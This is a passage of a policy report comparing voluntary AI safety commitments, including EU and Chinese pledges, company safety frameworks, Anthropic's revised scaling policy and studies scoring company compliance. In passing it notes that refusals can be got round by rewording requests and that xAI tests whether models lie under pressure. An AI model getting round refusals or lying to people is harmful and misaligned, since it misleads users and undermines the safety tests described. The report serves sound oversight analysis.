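Meta did sign the EU's other AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* describes the code's two sections. Under the first, companies that provide generative AI systems mark the audio, images, video and text the systems produce so that a computer can detect the marking. Under the second, organisations that use such systems put a visible label on deepfakes. They also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text or has editorial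 control over it. This code also rests on a duty in the AI Act, and that duty took effect in August 2026.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, about half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission. By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of these, 103 had signed the first section and 219 the second, so 56 had signed both.

Most of these signatories have little to do with building AI. They include the jeweller Bulgari, the airline Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek news sites. The total also slightly overstates how many separate organisations signed, because local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, together account for 14 signatures.

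The leading labs have all signed the first section, as have Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Amazon and xAI have not. Adobe, Stability AI and Midjourney haven't signed either, which is more surprising because all three make image generators and the code is largely about images. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not signatories, though Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, signed both sections.

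Meta had less to give up by accepting this code than the one it refused, which would explain its different responses. It had already set out in February 2024 how it would recognise and label AI material on its platforms, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, a Croatian report of its announcement. Even so, the company warned against confusing people with too many labels and against further regulatory complexity. Adding a machine-readable mark may take some engineering, but it doesn't delay a model or oblige anyone to tell a regulator what the model can do.

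The labelling code is an ethical commitment in the sense used here, but a narrow one. It addresses deception, a common harm, and covers application companies and ordinary businesses that the Seoul text did not. A signatory could comply fully and still release a model that helped people make weapons, as long as the model's output was labelled correctly.

### China's industry commitments

The Chinese scheme comes from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together technology companies and universities. The alliance dates from 2017 and had drafted a general pledge on self-discipline by 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). It has close links to the state, and its secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, also heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. A Chinese company may find an invitation from such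 a body harder to refuse than one from a British minister, so the signatures may be weaker evidence of the companies' own enthusiasm.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Ant Group. (The English version translates some names literally, so 01.ai appears as "Zero One Everything", and it lists MiniMax under its Chinese company name, Xiyu.) Some signatories are less obviously model developers: Megvii and SenseTime became known for face recognition, 360 sells security software, and China Mobile runs a phone network. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on this list, the Seoul list or either EU list.

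Zhipu had already signed at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments two months later. The other 14 firms in the Chinese scheme had not joined the international pledges, so the scheme filled a gap. In writing about Seoul, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of Chinese firms "a substantial limitation" of industry-led efforts.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. The table compares the two.

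| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team models before every release or update |
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
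| If safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop; the company has procedures for reducing risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure; weights not mentioned |
| Responsibility inside the company | Defined roles and enough resources | A designated leader and a specialist team |
| Openness | Report publicly on implementation, with exceptions; share more with governments | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
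| Outside evaluation | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | No specific promise; signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |

The Seoul and Chinese commitments are alike on teams, testing and disclosure, but they differ on what developers promise to do when a test goes badly. Suppose a developer's red team finds that a new model gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, and no filter reliably stops it. If the developer signed at Seoul, and its thresholds cover this case, it has promised not to release the model. If it signed only the Chinese text, it has promised to have a process for dealing with the risk and to tell the public about potential risks. It could keep both of those promises and still release the model on schedule. A "baseline" might work like a threshold if a company chose to define it that way, but signatories don't commit to that, or to publishing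 the baseline.

The tests also differ in emphasis. For large models, Chinese signatories give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are reasonable things to check before a hospital relies on a model, but they don't show whether it could help someone with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the main worry at Seoul.

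The Chinese signatories have promised more in one respect. They have to red-team even a mid-level model each time they release or update it, whereas the Seoul text may not apply to such a model. They also promise "appropriate safety measures" when they open-source their work, which is vague but relevant to open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A second version came out in Shanghai in July 2025 under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of research institutions. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carries the full text in Chinese and English. The new version adds a seventh commitment, to international cooperation and public education. The sixth, on frontier research, now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios".

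Elmgren and colleagues describe the 2025 revision as a slight expansion with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. That is right about misuse, but in December 2024 the companies had also promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and the 2025 version mentions none of these. The revision is therefore closer to the Seoul commitments on deliberate misuse but further from them on loss of control, and it still includes no promise to hold a model back.

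It is disputed whether DeepSeek still supports the scheme. Elmgren and colleagues found it "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader commented on their article that the second text was only a plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the first version. The published announcement is consistent with the reader's first point, since it names research institutes as the presenters and lists no companies. The claim about disclosures comes from an anonymous comment, and any such disclosures would be self-reported. DeepSeek's absence in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it stopped supporting the scheme.

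CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories through disclosure and "testing and verification". If it tests their models and publishes the results, the Chinese scheme could have better outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments, even though its promises are softer. There is some reason for doubt, because Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

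### Canada, South Korea and the Hiroshima reports

Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, and its signatories include Cohere, BlackBerry and the telecoms company Telus. The code covers accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks, but they don't set thresholds at which they would have to stop. Cohere later signed at Seoul as well, so in its case the Canadian code adds mainly commitments on fairness. The code is more significant for Telus, which signed none of the American or summit pledges.

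South Korea collected a second, less well-known promise from 14 companies at the 2024 summit, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The pledge is easy to confuse with the frontier commitments because companies made both in the same city in the same week. Naver and Samsung signed both. Kakao and LG AI Research, two other Korean developers, signed only the business pledge, which deals in general terms with responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI, and Kakao has not promised to withhold a dangerous model.

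In the Hiroshima process, companies report on their current practices instead of making promises. In 2023, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a standard set of questions based on the code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round.

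Each participating company fills in a questionnaire on how it identifies risks, secures its information, governs itself and marks AI content, among other things. It also describes its safety research and its work for wider human interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the full answers under each company's name, so readers can compare Rakuten with Google question by question, which they couldn't do with a list of signatures.

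*Hiroshima AI Process*, by the American policy centre CAIDP, lists 17 organisations that filed reports in the first wave, in April 2025. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Seven Japanese companies also filed, among them NTT, Fujitsu, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and none of the seven signed the White House or Seoul pledges. Reports also came from the Israeli developer AI21, from Telus and from a school, Fayston Preparatory. Meta, Amazon, xAI and Mistral did not file in that first wave.

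The school could take part because the scheme is open to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. The OECD doesn't certify or endorse the reports it publishes, and it asks organisations to update them every year. The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and asked organisations that wanted to be in its next review to submit reports by 1 September.

A Hiroshima report can thus fulfil part of what Seoul signatories promised on openness, but not the rest of their commitments. A developer could truthfully report that it sets no thresholds, would release a model whatever the tests showed, and lets nobody outside examine its work. It would still have participated properly, and its customers would at least know its policies.

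## What the published safety frameworks contain

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published the safety frameworks they had promised. Nine of the twelve are outside the leading labs: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Some of these nine frameworks are much like OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Others contain little about severe risks or about when the company would hold a model back.

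### How a framework works

Most frameworks promise stronger protections for more dangerous models and set out a procedure for applying them. Amazon's is fairly typical, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks side by side, quotes enough of it to show the steps.

1. Amazon starts from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model to severe harm. It has three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and AI that automates AI research.
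2. It sets a capability threshold for each one. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can coach a non-expert well enough to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", and if this help goes materially beyond what public research and tools already offer.
3. It tests its models during training, before release and before any major update, looking for the most a model can do.
4. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards. Some, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, keep people from drawing out the dangerous ability. Others protect the model's weights, because a thief who had them could remove the filters.
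5. Amazon tests the model again with the safeguards on. If they don't reduce the risk enough, it won't deploy the model until it has better ones.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who simply asks for help with a pathogen may get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the model cannot help. Someone else may later get past the refusal by rewording the request. METR calls the work of drawing out a model's full abilities "capability elicitation", and a company that skips it can pass its own tests because they were inadequate. OpenAI says that it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools attached, and that it treats even this result as a lower bound. Microsoft and G42 make similar promises, and G42 adds that it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages.

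Some smaller developers postpone full testing for dangerous abilities until their models are more capable. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to add a full set of these tests once one of its models scored above 50% on a programming benchmark, and to halt development if the tests weren't ready by then. G42 begins with benchmarks that take few resources to run. If its model scores below another company's model that evaluators have already found to be safely under a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under the threshold too. That presumption depends on the other company's evaluation being sound. Postponing the fuller tests is sensible for a company some way behind the frontier, since the commitment requires little work while its models are weak and more as they improve.

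### Counting the elements

When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, only the leading labs had published one. By METR's March 2025 edition, shortly after the Paris summit, twelve companies had, and the list was the same in December. METR checks each framework for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of model capabilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

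METR reports the results by element. Rearranging them by company gives these totals:

| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 each | None |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment; full elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development; full elicitation; timing of tests |
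| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; weight security; halting development; full elicitation |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds; halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of tests |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; both halting conditions; full elicitation; timing of tests |

On this count, three companies outside the leading labs match them fully, and Amazon nearly does. Company size explains less than one might expect, since G42 has all nine elements and the much larger Nvidia has five. All twelve companies included safeguards, accountability and updating, which are the easiest to promise because companies can meet them with existing practices. Full elicitation, one of the more laborious elements, is missing most often.

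The count is only a rough guide, though, because METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Its scores for Nvidia and Magic could easily have gone the other way. METR credits Nvidia with a halting condition for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", a phrase that doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. It gives Magic no credit for halting deployment, although Magic says that if its tests show a dangerous ability, it will require safeguards before making the model widely available.

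*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the strength of twelve companies' frameworks. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score 54%, which is triple the median, so the median must be about 18%. Scores are this low even though half the companies in METR's comparison have every element. The paper's main criticism is that the frameworks are vague, which makes it hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

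### Thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI, G42 and Microsoft each have nine elements in METR's comparison and a threshold for biological weapons. The thresholds differ in who the model would have to help and with what. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the table uses the "High" level, at which stronger safeguards begin. Both companies also have a higher level, "Critical".

| | OpenAI | G42 | Microsoft |
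|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Someone of medium skill, such as a science or engineering education |
| What the model helps them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Develop a biological weapon | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Help compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not specified | Not specified, but repeating public information counts as low risk |
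| New kinds of weapon | Critical level only | Yes, if the potential damage is substantially greater | Yes, if the model meaningfully helps an expert |
| If safeguards fall short | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may accept the remaining risk | Restrict deployment; pause development if security is the problem | Pause development and deployment |

A model that can guide a biology student through producing a known pathogen, but can't help with spreading it, would cross OpenAI's threshold. It would probably also cross G42's, depending on whether the pathogen alone counts as a "weapon". It might not reach Microsoft's High level, which also considers whether the student could deliver the threat.

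A different model might be too unreliable to help students but able to help an experienced virologist design a new biological agent. Microsoft would rate that model High. G42's definition would cover it if the new agent could do much more damage than existing ones. OpenAI's High level covers help for novices with known threats, so the model wouldn't meet any OpenAI threshold unless the agent was dangerous enough for the Critical level. None of the three companies is stricter in every case, and G42's definition isn't obviously looser than OpenAI's, although G42 is by far the least known of the three.

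The point of comparison may matter more in the long run. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a fixed standard. Amazon compares it with whatever is publicly available. If another company releases an open-weight model that gives the same dangerous help, Amazon could reasonably conclude that its own model adds nothing and is under the threshold. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which has a similar effect. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere for free. But two developers with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model as the baseline, and neither would exceed its own threshold.

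xAI uses numbers where most companies use descriptions. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders with the questions could check this, which is more than one can say for "meaningful uplift". But the test measures how often the safeguards fail and not how much harm an answer could do. xAI also requires that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. A precise threshold can still be a lax one.

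### Which harms the frameworks cover

Cohere's framework has the fewest elements and also covers different risks from the others. It mainly addresses people using Cohere's models to produce malware or material that sexually exploits children, and outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as insecure code or an answer that leads to illegal discrimination. The safeguards include lists of blocked terms, filters, human review and strict controls on access to Cohere's systems.

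For a bank that wants to use a language model in lending, Cohere's framework is arguably more relevant than OpenAI's. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but it has no thresholds for what might go wrong with a loan application. METR's nine elements mostly fit safety commitments, while many of Cohere's promises are what this comparison calls ethical commitments, so Cohere's low count doesn't mean that it ignores harm.

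Cohere promised at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, but its published framework contains none. The framework also gives no condition for withholding a model. If Cohere trained a model that could help someone make a weapon, outsiders couldn't tell from the framework what the company would do.

Nvidia and Naver have no thresholds either, though both cover severe risks. Nvidia lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and "at-scale" unlawful discrimination. Naver covers loss of control and misuse. It aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold.

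A framework can have a full set of elements and still cover few risks. Meta's lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, and G42's lists only cyberattacks and biological risks. Neither has a threshold for a model that escapes human control, a risk that xAI and Naver both cover with fewer elements. By December 2025, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had gone further than one leading lab on cyberattacks. All four had set thresholds for them, while Anthropic had only named cyber operations as something to investigate.

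### Signatories without a framework

In December 2025 METR listed six Seoul signatories that had not published a framework:

- 01.ai
- Inflection
- MiniMax
- Mistral
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for "on-device" AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other gadget rather than in a data centre.

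By December, the six signatories that hadn't published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, were about ten months late. MiniMax and 01.ai had joined only days before the deadline, but by then that was a weak excuse. The expense of writing a framework is also a weak excuse, since METR offers a free example for companies that haven't reached the frontier, and Naver and Magic both published something.

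A company may have a framework it hasn't published. Mistral has signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, so if it has a model advanced enough to fall under the code's safety chapter, regulators may have read a framework that the public hasn't seen. There is no comparable reason to think the other five have unpublished frameworks.

METR's list of missing frameworks covers only companies that had promised one, so it leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had neither promised nor published one. Every company in METR's comparison had signed the Seoul commitments, ten of them at the summit and Magic and Nvidia later. This is some evidence that the pledge made a difference, but not very strong, because companies willing to write a framework were also more likely to sign, and the leading labs had published theirs before the summit.

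### Voluntary and required frameworks in 2026

In March 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, still counted twelve companies. It isn't clear whether any of the six latecomers has published a framework since. Most of the known changes in 2026 were to existing documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

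All twelve companies had a framework by March 2025, before California passed its law and the EU published its code, so the original documents were voluntary, although the companies could see that regulation was coming. Later revisions are harder to classify because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code also calls for one. One of the biggest American developers publishing a framework in 2026 may therefore be complying with the law rather than making a voluntary commitment.

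Anthropic covers its voluntary commitments and its legal obligations in separate documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI seems to have done something similar. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses an OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework, and the newer document is probably the one meant for regulators. When a company has a single document, as Meta and xAI did in 2025, readers can't easily tell which promises it would keep if the law changed.

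Legal requirements won't necessarily be more demanding than voluntary frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. The EU's code, however, goes further than some voluntary frameworks. Signatories with the most advanced models must divide each large-scale risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Cohere has signed the code, and the Cohere framework that METR reviewed would not be enough if the company trained a model that advanced.

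### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The leading labs' promises have changed too. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the version METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic said it would pause training if its security wasn't good enough for a more capable model. It also said that, as a last resort, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

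On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. At higher capability levels, the old policy would have required Anthropic alone to have security good enough to stop hackers working for a state. Such security is now a recommendation to the industry.

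Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse. If even one of those competitors can't make the argument, the second condition isn't met.

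Anthropic's main justification is that no developer controls the overall risk. It argues that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping the company's model training wouldn't "actually help anyone".

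Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and no company could provide some of the protections alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

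In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes another problem. The company's leaders thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. Meeting the requirements by then could have meant pausing for years, and he felt that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments, since staff would have had a strong reason to find that a model was still below a threshold.

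Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of a junior researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The new policy no longer has that threshold. This could support Karnofsky, since the threshold had become very hard to apply, or his critics, since Anthropic removed it just as its models were getting close.

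Some of those critics replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. A third objection was that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not really committed to anything. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

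Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund explain that it had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund initially had a rather negative view of the rewrite, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a pause would have been an alarming public signal, and a report that concedes the danger while defending the release would not have the same effect.

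The rewrite also added some commitments. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted much of the text. Otherwise the company largely assesses itself.

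The change could affect other developers more than Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company talks itself into one small concession after another. The Future of Life Institute has since recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. By November 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In an April revision, Anthropic had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

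By the end of 2025, some of the other developers had made stronger written commitments to stop than Anthropic made a few months later. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Meta said it would stop developing a model that crossed its critical threshold, and G42 said it would pause if it couldn't secure a model's weights. None of these passages makes an exception for what competitors are doing, although Meta's threshold includes one through the word "uniquely". These commitments are also less of a burden for a company whose models are further from its thresholds. Anthropic gave up its version when it expected to reach the higher thresholds soon, and the others may feel the same pressure when their models reach that point.

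## Studies that score what companies have done

A company can publish a safety framework and then ignore it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had actually done. Two regular ratings, the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also cover companies that signed few pledges or none.

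All three studies depend mainly on what companies make public, so they show whether a company has published evidence of good conduct. Such evidence is stronger than a published plan, but it doesn't prove that the company carried the plan out. On this evidence, most companies outside the leading labs do much worse than the labs, though Microsoft comes close on the White House commitments and IBM is far ahead of everyone on transparency.

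### Scoring the White House signatories

The eight White House commitments are too loosely worded to score directly, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, seven indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for people who report flaws. A company gets a point for an indicator only if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes.

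The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They used an AI search tool to find more, and they ignored leaks and news reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 363 of these (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

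The scorers disagreed on a quarter of the scores, which is fairly high given that two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in company documents. About seven indicators per company were disputed, so a gap of one or two points between two companies means very little.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). It missed the points for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting which uses suit the model, empowering its trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Each indicator has equal weight, so a programme to detect insider threats counts as much as a paragraph on suitable uses.

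| Companies | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score is 53%, compared with 52% in an earlier version of the paper. The published text lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages are only correct if Adobe scored 50%. The leading labs average 80% and the other thirteen companies 47%. Scores among those thirteen vary widely, with Microsoft one point below Google and Apple close to zero.

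The six companies with the highest scores are also the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They average 74%, and the other ten average 41%. Membership may help a little, because the Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, and belonging to it was the main way companies earned a point for sharing information about risks. But its members are also among the richest companies in the industry, with plenty of staff to write documents.

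Companies that signed early also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 average 69%, and the eight that joined that September average 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. But this is almost the same as the finding about the Forum, because six of the seven July signatories are its members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. So signing early seems to make little difference outside the biggest developers.

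### Which promises had the most evidence

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, earning 8 of a possible 48 points (17%). Eleven of the sixteen got none, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points available. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats.

The researchers accept that companies have a good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description might help a thief, but they point out that at least one company earned each of the three points. A company can evidently say that it restricts access to its weights without explaining how to bypass the restriction.

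Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and eight scored zero. This low score is harder to excuse, because companies have good reason to advertise such a reward. People who don't know about the reward won't send in reports.

The companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still a good score. Of those eight, only Apple got no points.

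Some of the other points were easy to get. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which they would do in advertising anyway. They also all got credit for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

Companies earned far fewer of the points that required more outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Google earned neither point, and nor did any company beyond the leading labs.

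### What a low score means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have broken it, or kept it without publishing enough evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required signatories to publish anything, so a company could in principle have kept the other seven and still scored badly.

Wang and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that the companies made these promises in public, say they favour transparency, and decide for themselves what to release. That is a fair way to judge accountability, but it doesn't justify reading Apple's 13% as the share of promises Apple kept, especially as Apple signed only five months before the cut-off.

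Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They still awarded the point because their rule was to credit any constructive step, even if the company did something contrary elsewhere.

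Eight companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers didn't always accept those accounts. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting and wanted evidence that Meta had shared information in other ways too. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but got no point for it because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Both decisions seem right, although the commitments are vague enough that Meta could dispute the first.

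The commitment on weights doesn't suit companies that train few or no models, but the points they get for watermarks more than make up for the ones they lose on weights. Palantir, for example, got 11 of 30 points, or 37%. It got all four points for watermarks, presumably because it makes no images or audio, and none of the three for weights. Without those two commitments, it would have 7 of 23, or 30%.

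A more serious limitation is that every company in the study had signed. Without scores for similar companies that hadn't signed, or scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much signing changed what companies did. OpenAI might have done all 25 things without signing. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether anything changed. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already lists its commitments alongside its actions, though the page is the company's own account.

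The scores are also nearly two years old. They describe companies at the end of 2024, before most of the safety frameworks existed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies. Two of them, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, signed none of the American or international pledges.

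The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the areas they knew about. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area scores, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

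| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
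| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

("Existential safety" here means preparing for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mistral was not in the previous edition.)

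The leading labs average 2.32, roughly a C+, and the other six companies average 0.75, roughly a D-. The gap is largest in risk assessment, where all three leading labs got a C+ and four of the other six companies got an F. The experts had little or nothing to assess for those four.

The labs' own work has large gaps too. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to test whether the flagship model under review helped people do more harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

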